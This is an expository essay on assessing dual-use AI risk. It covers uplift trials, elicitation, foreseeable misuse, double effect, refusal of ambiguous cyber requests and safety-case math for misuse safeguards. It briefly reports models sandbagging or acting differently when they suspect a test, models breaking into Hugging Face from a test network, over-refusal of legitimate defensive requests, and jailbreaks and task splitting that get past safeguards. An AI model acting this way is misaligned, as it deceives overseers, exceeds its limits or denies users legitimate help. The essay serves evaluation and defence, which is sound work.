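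Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to make better use of the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that means about two more successes per hundred people, with a range from two fewer to nine more. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason for some caution, but the upper end of the range makes a tenfold increase look very unlikely for those AI models when used by those novices.

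Some of the reasons for the small effect appear in the participants' chat records. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

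The models in this trial are well over a year old. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, but Opus 4.1 arrived in its last week. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes in analyzing sequences and writing protocols, and they warn against treating their result as the worst case. A better model can fix wrong DNA sequences, and few participants got through that part of the work. Poor manual technique may be slower to change, though software that tracked a beginner's hands could help there too.

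An assessor looking at a late-2026 model should therefore not use the 1.42. The trial is more useful for its design and its internet-only group, which gives a rough idea of how hard the work is without AI. Even that group's results overstate how well a real novice would do, because Hong and colleagues left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Companies also need a way to compare methods. If a new prompting technique adds four points on one benchmark and a new tool adds nine on another, the raw scores don't show which is the bigger advance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement.

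The calculation needs a curve that shows how scores rise with training compute when nothing else changes. The assessor then:

1. takes a model trained with an amount of compute C₀ and applies the enhancement;
2. records the enhanced model's score;
3. finds on the curve the amount of compute, C₁, at which an ordinary model would reach that score;
4. divides C₁ by C₀.

For example, one model might score 40%, while another from the same family with five times as much compute scores 50%. If better prompting raises the first model's score to 50%, the prompting has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

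Davidson and colleagues reviewed five types of enhancement, without running experiments of their own: tools, prompting, scaffolding, data generation, and selecting the best of several answers. Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The researchers concluded that many people could afford to enhance a frontier model, which would make enhancements hard to govern.

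Those figures describe the techniques and models of 2023. Developers have since built some of those techniques into ordinary training, so the figures don't apply directly to current models. The more recent harness experiment by Lbath and colleagues supports the point that cheap changes around a model can replace a lot of training, but they compared numbers of attempts, which can't be converted into pretraining compute.

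The unit exaggerates small gains on tasks where scores hardly improve with scale, which is a problem when measuring unusual skills. If ten times the compute adds one percentage point, an enhancement that adds two points has a compute-equivalent gain of 100, although no user would notice it. A single enhancement can also have very different gains on different tasks. The company with the repair recipe would need separate estimates for fixing flaws and exploiting them, because an average would hide the difference that the assessor wants to know about.

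### Why tests underestimate

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. This effort, called elicitation, includes writing good prompts, building a suitable harness and giving the model enough time. On The Last Ones, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, performance was still rising at that limit. The test therefore measured what the model could do within the limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get more out of the model.

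Attackers can also try again, so a model that usually fails can still be useful to them. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, but they won't see the failures of an attacker who is looking for flaws in a copy of the software on their own computer.

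Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set sensible rules for testing what a model can do. Testers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, so they tested versions without safety training, which can hide a model's abilities. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to forecast, informally, how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

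Anthropic's first policy was more exact, requiring testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below the danger level. Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024, explaining in the changelog of its current policy that specific methods go out of date and that there wasn't yet enough science to justify a precise buffer. Those reasons are probably right, but dropping the numbers makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the testers tried hard enough.

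Whether weak elicitation is a flaw in a test depends on the threat model. In the Cambridge trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and many probably got less out of the models than an expert would have. The trial's result is realistic for a novice working alone, but too low for one who has joined an online group that shares good prompts.

Measurements can also be wrong because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

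In 96% of cases, a model might consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving any differently as a result. Testers can hardly check this, because they would want to compare cases where the model was suspicious with cases where it wasn't, and only about 20 of 500 tests would be in the unsuspicious group. Those 20 would probably also be unusual in other ways.

The figure bears most directly on tests of behavior. If a model acts well because it thinks someone is watching, the company will overrate its safety. In tests of ability, a model may deliberately do badly to appear less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of this, although AISI reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. They can also fine-tune the model on correct answers, which should bring out an ability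 it has been holding back, but they may not have correct answers for the hardest hacking tasks.

A high score is therefore more trustworthy than a low one. A model can't fake breaking into a network, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy is solid evidence of ability under those conditions. Sol's failure is weaker evidence, since a better harness or a larger budget might have changed the result. A company that claims its repair model can't write working exploits has to show that skilled people tried hard to make it write them and failed.

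### When small gains add up

A company may test each new method properly and still miss a large change. Suppose it requires a full reassessment whenever a model's abilities rise by the equivalent of four times the training compute. It then makes three improvements to the repair model: a round of reinforcement learning, a better harness and a tool for searching code. Each is worth 1.8 times the compute. None comes near the limit, so three different teams approve them. Together they give:

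1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8

The company has gone well past its own trigger without anyone noticing. Three gains of only 1.6 would have been enough.

Multiplying assumes that the improvements are independent, and often they aren't. The reinforcement learning may teach the model to check its work, and the new harness may prompt it to do the same. If the harness and the tool each contributed a factor of only 1.4 on top of the training, the total would be about 3.5, still under the limit. Improvements can also reinforce each other. A search tool may be almost useless to a model that stops after ten steps, but very useful once the harness keeps it going. The only way to find the total effect is to test the improvements together.

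It helps to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the one just before it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It defined that phrase as either a fourfold rise in Effective Compute, Anthropic's measure of performance gains from extra computing and better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

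Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. If the company in the example had followed this policy and made its three changes over four months, it might not have triggered an assessment. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining, and all three changes came later. If Davidson and colleagues' figures for 2023 were roughly right, a typical single enhancement could have been worth more than the fourfold limit. However, the executive in charge of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could order an assessment at any time.

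Anthropic doubled the waiting period from three months to six in 2024 because frequent tests were taking its teams' effort away from thorough ones. A company that retested everything after each small change would probably do it badly.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no numerical trigger for retesting. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and analyzes a model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed publicly.

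| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on capability | Four times the Effective Compute on relevant tests | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, with no number attached |
| Trigger based on time | Six months of accumulated improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Compared with | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analyzed in public |
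| Models used only inside the company | Same triggers as other models | Separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model's misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those already analyzed |

The newer policy's regular reports should reveal gradual improvements even if no single one attracts attention. They cover safeguards and threat models as well as abilities, which fits the conditional approach better than a capability score alone.

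But the company decides when "significantly" applies, and outsiders can't tell when it does. It is also unclear whether the separate analysis covers a new harness or tool around an existing model, since the trigger is a model release. A company could keep the regular reports and add a cumulative limit, tested on the complete product with all its tools. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as the fourfold one was, but someone could at least notice if the company crossed it.

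A model's capabilities can also change while its name stays the same. When AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. That difference alone could be luck. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them, the later one would have six or more about 18% of the time. But the later version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, that no earlier model had solved. An approval for "Mythos Preview" that didn't specify the version could have covered both.

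Even a perfect assessment of one company's product misses what people can do by combining it with others. Someone with a harmful goal can divide the work so that each system gets a piece that looks harmless, or use a capable model with safeguards for the difficult parts and a weaker model without them for the parts the first would refuse. Each system may have passed its own tests, and each developer may find nothing wrong in its records. The relevant uplift is therefore what the new system adds for someone who already has all the others. A company can measure this by having its red team use competitors' products and freely available models alongside its own.

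## Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Uplift measures what people could do with a model. To judge the repair recipe, an assessor also has to predict what people will do with it, including those the company never meant to serve.

### Two legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes an AI system's "intended purpose" from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, the intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

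The concepts of intended use and foreseeable misuse come from product safety. A ladder maker knows that some customers will stand on the top step, whatever the label says. Changing the design before selling thousands of ladders works better than asking every customer to be careful, so the maker should plan for that mistake, but not for misuse it couldn't reasonably predict. EU machinery rules referred to foreseeable misuse in almost the same words years before the AI Act did.

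The comparison with ladders is limited because careless people make much the same mistakes every year, while criminals look for whatever the designer overlooked and change their methods when the designer fixes it.

The Act uses these definitions mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of such systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The EU has postponed these duties for many high-risk uses, including hiring, to December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A general coding model probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act has a separate concept of "systemic risk". Its definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and security, and doesn't mention the provider's purpose.

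### Why a stated purpose is not enough

Developers used to train a separate model for each problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, so assessing the model also meant assessing its use. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that general-purpose models have weakened this connection between a model and its use. The use still determines which risks matter. An occasional false summary hardly matters for a film review, but it could be costly for a legal contract. However, a general-purpose model will have many uses besides the one its provider writes down.

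A provider can also forbid a use in writing while knowing that it will happen. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a customer's company does it anyway. Under the AI Act, that company could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of one. This is a reasonable way to deal with an employer that has lawyers and a personnel department, but it does nothing about a criminal gang, which will ignore those duties along with the terms of use. Microsoft's ban on screening applications would also be evidence that it foresaw the misuse.

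Counting every conceivable misuse against a method would be just as unhelpful. People can write ransom notes in a text editor and plan a fraud in a spreadsheet, so a company that had to rule out all misuse could release almost nothing. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues consider it very hard to test a model for every possible accident or misuse in biology, and recommend starting with abilities that could lead to pandemics.

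### A test of foreseeability

A usable test has to fall somewhere between these extremes. One option is to call a misuse foreseeable if an assessor can supply:

- an actor, meaning a particular kind of person, group or AI system with realistic skills and resources;
- a plausible route from the model to the harm, using things that the actor has or could get;
- evidence that such actors have a motive, or that somebody has done something similar before.

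For the repair recipe, the results might look like this:

| Possible misuse | Actor | Route | Motive or precedent | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a hospital's unpatched software | A gang with two programmers and a paid account | Ask for a repair, then use what it reveals about the flaw | Ransom money; gangs have attacked hospitals before | Yes |
| Breaking into outside systems during a test | The model itself | A badly isolated test network | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Yes |
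| Cheating on programming homework | A student | Paste in the assignment | Students already do this with other models | Yes, but the harm is small |
| Shutting down every power grid in Europe at once | Nobody in particular | Unclear, since grids differ and have human operators | No known case | No |

If a misuse meets the test for foreseeability, the company has to include it in the assessment. That doesn't by itself make the release unacceptable. If it did, the prospect of students cheating on their homework would be enough to block a release.

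The answers can change over time. Before July 2026, an assessor would have had less evidence for the second row. However, California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Because the test requires a motive or a precedent, it can also miss something new. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe Australian scientists who wanted to control plagues of mice with an infectious contraceptive. They accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, and people feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. Miller and Selgelid suggest that nobody could realistically have predicted this result, but the scientists knew about it by the time they published. A company should therefore repeat the test at each new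 decision, and certainly after a surprising result.

Less evidence of possible misuse should also be needed when the harm would be very severe. Miller and Selgelid describe a crude measure of danger, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. By that measure even an unlikely pandemic is a serious danger, so it might be enough to identify someone who might cause one and a way they could do it, even if nobody has tried.

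Pannu and colleagues would go further and have evaluators look for dangerous abilities instead of particular threat scenarios, because nobody can predict exactly how terrorists will misuse biology. This is a good reason to keep the descriptions of actors and routes fairly general. "A trained biologist with a laboratory" is more useful than a named sect with a detailed plan. If the descriptions become too general, though, everything passes the test again, so the assessor has to judge how general to make them.

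### The drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software for designing molecules normally avoided toxic ones, but the company's researchers adjusted it to seek toxicity for a conference talk on dual use. In under six hours, the software proposed deadly compounds, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Suuberg (2022), in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, puts the number of candidate molecules at 40,000.

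The researchers needed only a small change because the software already predicted toxicity to avoid toxic molecules, and the same prediction can be used to find them. Anyone who looked at the design and asked what would happen if the goal were reversed could have foreseen this use. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where one of the researchers worked, called the result a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery, so companies in the field could no longer reasonably claim that they hadn't been warned.

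To reward a model for removing a flaw, the training system has to check whether the flaw can still cause trouble. If a company publishes this training method, someone could adapt it to reward a model when the flaw can still cause trouble.

The experiment is weak evidence that AI can give someone a chemical weapon. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* makes clear that the software only predicted that the molecules would be potent. Nobody made any of them. To use one as a weapon, a person would have to produce, store and deliver it, and the experiment tested none of those steps. The total of 40,000 candidates is also less informative than it sounds, because software can keep proposing more for as long as it runs, and nobody knows how many would work.

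von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. For a small group that can't make the known ones, a list of new ones probably adds very little. It might be more useful to a government with skilled chemists, so an assessor should consider that government as a separate actor.

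### Double effect

A company may be right to go ahead even if it foresees a harm. The doctrine of double effect is a well-known attempt to explain when. It goes back to the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defense if they aim to save their own lives and not to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who cause equal numbers of civilian deaths. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other attacks a military target knowing that civilians will die as a result. Under the doctrine, the first bomber acts wrongly, but the second bomber's attack may be permissible.

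Suzanne Uniacke, a philosopher, sets out four conditions in her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). They apply to selling the repair model as follows:

1. The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral. Selling a tool that repairs software meets this condition.
2. The company must not intend the harm. Uniacke's way of checking is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the harm happened not to occur. The company could sell just as many repairs if none of its customers ever attacked anybody, so it passes. It would fail if its sales forecast depended on subscriptions from criminals.
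3. The harm must not be the means to the good. The model repairs software without anyone having to attack a hospital. A company that leaked attack tools so that frightened hospitals would buy its patches would fail.
4. The good must be important enough to compensate for the harm. The doctrine has no formula for this, so the company still has to weigh the two.

Some versions add a duty to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. This may be the hardest condition for the company to meet. The company could set up the model to return a patch without the input that triggers the flaw, but customers would then find it harder to check the repair, and the company might lose sales. A skilled attacker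 could still learn about the flaw by comparing the old and new code, but this would take more work.

Miller and Selgelid advise looking for a third option before accepting a trade-off. For example, scientists might publish a dangerous finding without the details that most readers would need to repeat the experiment.

The second condition is hard to apply because the company deliberately trains the model to find flaws. It therefore intends an ability that is useful for attacks, though it doesn't intend any attacks. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that it is hard to call them side effects. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

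People's judgments of intention may also be biased. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. An assessor who already dislikes the company may therefore decide that it intended the harm, and then treat that as an independent reason to condemn the company.

Outsiders can't observe intentions. Miller and Selgelid suggest looking at physical evidence, such as whether a laboratory has more of a pathogen than it needs for protective research. Someone assessing the repair model could look at its training tasks. If thousands of them rewarded working attacks, the company would have trouble explaining them as repair work.

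### When somebody else does the harm

Uniacke does not consider dual use a standard case of double effect. In the standard cases, the harm follows directly from the act and is nearly certain. With dual use, a developer contributes to the harm only indirectly, and somebody else has to decide to commit a crime. The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* takes the other view and explains dual use through the doctrine of double effect.

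Some scientists respond to such cases by saying that the uses of their work are not their concern. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism. One could argue in its favor that scientists are good at making discoveries, while governments and police are better placed to prevent crimes. This argument is fairly plausible for basic research decades away from any use. It's a poor excuse for a company that chooses its customers and runs the model on its own servers, since nobody else is as well placed to notice misuse.

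Uniacke proposes that people are responsible for harm someone else does if they could reasonably have foreseen it and they provided the means or opportunity. Her example is a bartender who knows that sooner or later, despite taking care, he will serve somebody who then drives drunk. He has to take this into account when he accepts the job, and he has a stronger duty to prevent it than a passerby would. The driver is still to blame for driving, but the bartender has to be able to justify his own actions.

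She contrasts this with someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, even though they have threatened to torture a hostage. This person foresees the torture but hasn't given the Gestapo the means to carry it out. Uniacke leaves open whether people can sometimes be responsible without meeting both of her conditions.

If a gang used the repair model to attack a hospital, the company would meet both conditions. Unlike most bartenders, it would also have a record of what each customer had asked for.

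A company might accept some responsibility but argue that harm done by criminals should count for less. In another chapter of the same book, Thomas Douglas lists three possible reasons for this: the researcher merely allowed the harm, didn't intend it, or was at most an accomplice to someone else's wrongdoing. He shows how to include these reasons in a calculation by giving some outcomes less weight, but doesn't decide whether the reasons are sound.

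Suppose a launch would save 30 lives through repairs and lead to 40 deaths through attacks. If all lives count equally, the net result is a loss of 10 lives. If the company gives deaths caused by criminals half weight, the result is a net gain of 10. Because the discount turns a net loss into a net gain, the company should at least say how large it is and why.

The benefits usually depend on other people's choices too. A patch protects a hospital only if somebody installs it. If the company discounts the harm from attacks because a criminal has to choose to carry them out, it may have to discount the benefit of patches for the same reason. A supporter of the discount could reply that only wrongful choices reduce the company's responsibility. That might be a good reason for a court to punish the company less than the attacker, but it is a weaker reason to launch something the company expects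 to cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Identical requests

A company may foresee a misuse and still fail to recognize it when it happens. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* gives the example of a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a type of memory error. The question could come from a security researcher or from a hacker working for a hostile government.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request, and 990 of them are defenders and ten are attackers. If the model refuses, it turns away 990 legitimate users, but if it answers, it helps the ten attackers too. No rule based only on the text of the request can separate the two groups, because they sent the same text.

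Many models do worse than this because they react to individual words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in defending computer networks and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them were legitimate. The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one that its developer had focused on safety. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Saying that the work was authorized didn't remove the effect. The sample included no attackers, so the study can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have prevented.

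An attacker can avoid suspicious words, claim to be testing their own system, or divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Irregular points out that a port scanner, which looks for open connections on a computer, just combines a script that makes a list with code that connects to a port. A filter that checks each message separately may approve both parts. A strict filter can therefore block honest defenders who use the normal vocabulary while letting through attackers who know to avoid it.

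In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests by their technical substance rather than their wording or the user's stated intentions, because anyone can lie about their intentions. Their framework covers how much a request contributes to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it.

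The framework should reduce the silliest refusals. It also helps a company decide which mistake would do less harm, refusing defenders or helping attackers. If defenders often need some basic help that adds little to an attack, the model should probably give it to everyone. If a request is for a complete, advanced attack that few defenders need, refusing everyone may be better. But a company can't use the framework to tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same text. Linder and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their last criterion, which depends on who usually sends such requests as well as what they contain.

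Even experts often need more than the text of a request to judge whether it is benign or high-risk. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 requests, and the researchers kept 150, split equally among benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The experts discussed the cases because the classification often depended on missing details about authorization, which no mechanical rule could supply. The researchers chose the equal split, so it doesn't show how common ambiguous requests are in practice.

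A company therefore needs information from outside the message. Irregular suggests considering how long someone has used the system and what they have asked before. A request to exploit a flaw that became public yesterday is more worrying than the same request about an old flaw that most people have patched. Besides simply answering or refusing, the company can answer and monitor the account, or ask for proof of identity first.

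For the repair model, it would often be most useful to know whether the user has permission to work on the software. A company can sometimes check this by connecting the model only to a customer's own code repository. That works less well for open-source software, which anyone may download and repair. Hospitals use open-source software too, so a gang targeting them could ask for help with the same code as the volunteers who maintain it.

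## Whether the safeguards are enough

If a company can't always tell a repair from the start of an attack, its model will sometimes help attackers, whatever safeguards it uses. To judge whether those safeguards are enough, an assessor has to estimate how often this will happen and how much harm will follow.

A list of safeguards doesn't provide that estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all the association's member companies had outlined measures against misuse by July 2025. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey by the research center GovAI, sorts current practice into five kinds: data filtering, safety training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. An evaluation doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it should show the company whether the other measures work and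 what conditions to attach to a release.

Two companies can do all five and still offer very different protection. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found some systems much harder to jailbreak than others. AISI attributed the difference mainly to how much effort and money each company had put into its defenses. Outsiders have trouble judging these differences themselves. In January 2025, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, described safeguards as often brittle and noted that few techniques existed to test them under real conditions. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses, and large differences in how much developers disclose.

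AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers developers a five-step plan and a template for doing better. In outline, a developer should:

1. state whom the safeguards have to stop, and from doing what;
2. describe the safeguards;
3. collect evidence that they work;
4. plan how to keep testing them after release;
5. argue that all this is enough to meet the requirement in step 1.

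The fifth step is the difficult one. Suppose a red team needs 30 hours to get past the repair model's safeguards. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many attackers would put in 30 hours and what they would achieve afterwards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this gap between test results and decisions as a key remaining challenge, and presents a worked example of how to close it.

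### A safety case, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to show that expected harm stays below some limit with the safeguards on, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues first limit the threat to novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who work for more than two weeks towards one kind of large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

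The developer then builds its case as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers. Its members can word the requests however they like, take them in any order, and use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale online. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).
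3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
4. The developer puts those times into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant would add in a year. If the estimate is above the limit, it doesn't release the assistant.
5. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses.
6. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

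The case treats safeguards as a way to slow misuse, though they rarely make it impossible. A novice who gives up after a month will have done less by then if safeguards slowed the work.

A red team that keeps losing its accounts can't do much testing, so the developer leaves the accounts open during the main test, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to open new accounts to work out how large the penalty should be. Clymer and colleagues also want red-teamers to earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and to own no shares in the company.

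Writing this design down is useful even if readers don't accept it, because an outsider who thinks the red team was too small, or that attackers would have more money than assumed, can point to the step they think fails. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring documents of this kind, and ways to use safeguard tests to estimate residual risk, the risk left after safeguards.

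### The mathematics

The uplift model compares a world with the protected assistant to a world without it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

In each world, the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage when an attempt succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*. The integral averages that chance over all attackers.

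Only *p* differs between the two worlds. R(none) uses the success curve for people who have no assistant. (The printed paper has the unprotected assistant's curve in that formula, which must be a slip, since the result would not describe a world without the assistant.) R(post) uses the curve for the protected assistant, which the developer gets by shifting the unprotected one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

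If a novice needs *r* answers and would get *Q* of them a week from an assistant without safeguards, the work takes *r*/*Q* weeks. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) weeks, which the novice spends looking for ways around them. The novice then has the same chance of success as without the safeguards, but *E*(*r*) weeks later.

In an invented case, attackers make 100 attempts a year. In 80 of them the attacker gives up after 4 weeks, and in the other 20 after 20 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.25 points with the assistant without safeguards. The safeguards make everything take three times as long.

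Together, the attackers put in 80 × 4 + 20 × 20 = 720 weeks a year. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

- without the assistant: 720 × 0.0005 = 0.36
- with the unprotected assistant: 720 × 0.0025 = 1.8
- with the protected assistant: (720 ÷ 3) × 0.0025 = 0.6

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 1.44 extra successes a year to 0.24. If a success killed 1,000 people on average, the release would still cause 240 expected deaths a year, and the company would have to decide separately whether any benefit could justify that.

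The 20 patient attackers account for 400 of the 720 weeks, so a fifth of the people create more than half of the risk. Safeguards that only discourage the impatient would leave most of the risk in place.

### How much depends on the tripling

Suppose the company has set its limit at 0.3 extra successes a year. The protected assistant passes with 0.24, but not by much:

| Safeguards multiply the time needed by | Expected successes a year | Uplift | Within the limit of 0.3? |
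|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1.80 | 1.44 | No |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.54 | No |
| 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | No |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0 | Yes |

The verdict changes at a factor of about 2.7. A red team slightly less skilled than the attackers could easily measure a factor of 3 when the true factor was 2.5. Beyond a factor of 5, the formula gives a negative uplift because the assistant would slow attackers down. A cautious assessor should count that as zero, since attackers can always stop using the assistant.

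It also matters when the safeguards slow attackers down. Tripling adds work to every request. But attackers may find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a field, and then work at full speed. If finding one takes two weeks, attackers who give up after four weeks lose half their time, but patient attackers lose only a tenth. Expected successes are then 1.3 and uplift is 0.94. The search would have to take eight weeks to protect people as well as the tripling does.

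The other inputs are no more certain. If novices' chance without AI were 0.02 points a week instead of 0.05, the uplift with tripling would be about 0.46, over the limit. Experts guessed the number of attempts per year, and the result is proportional to that number.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. Schuett, Williams and colleagues would give such estimates a smaller role. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, they recommend safety cases for the most capable models but advise against letting a comparison between a risk estimate and a risk threshold determine whether to deploy. The invented case gives some support to both views. A pass at 0.24 means little when plausible inputs give 0.46 or 0.94, but the calculation did show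 that patient attackers and universal jailbreaks matter most, which a list of safeguards would not show.

### Requests, red teams and attackers

A test of safeguards is only as good as the requests it uses. Making a known virus takes a fairly definite series of steps, so experts can write down most of what a novice would have to ask, but there are many more ways to break into a computer. For threats like that, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If people can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

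This is awkward for the repair recipe because the attacker's request that looks most like legitimate work is a request for a repair, which the model is supposed to grant. A red team would need no time to get past the safeguards, so the multiplier for that part of an attack would be 1.

The case also assumes that the red team is at least as able as the attackers. This assumption seems safe for novices working alone, since few of the beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial would have been as skilled as professional jailbreakers. Clymer and colleagues add to the safety margin by letting red-teamers submit answers repeatedly and see how each one scored. A real novice would have to test the instructions in a laboratory to learn whether they worked.

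Red-teamers have to obey the law, so they can't steal somebody's identity to open an account. Instead, the developer has to ask experts how much time that would save a real attacker. NIST points out that imitating real attackers can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, and that a company may not know what resources attackers have.

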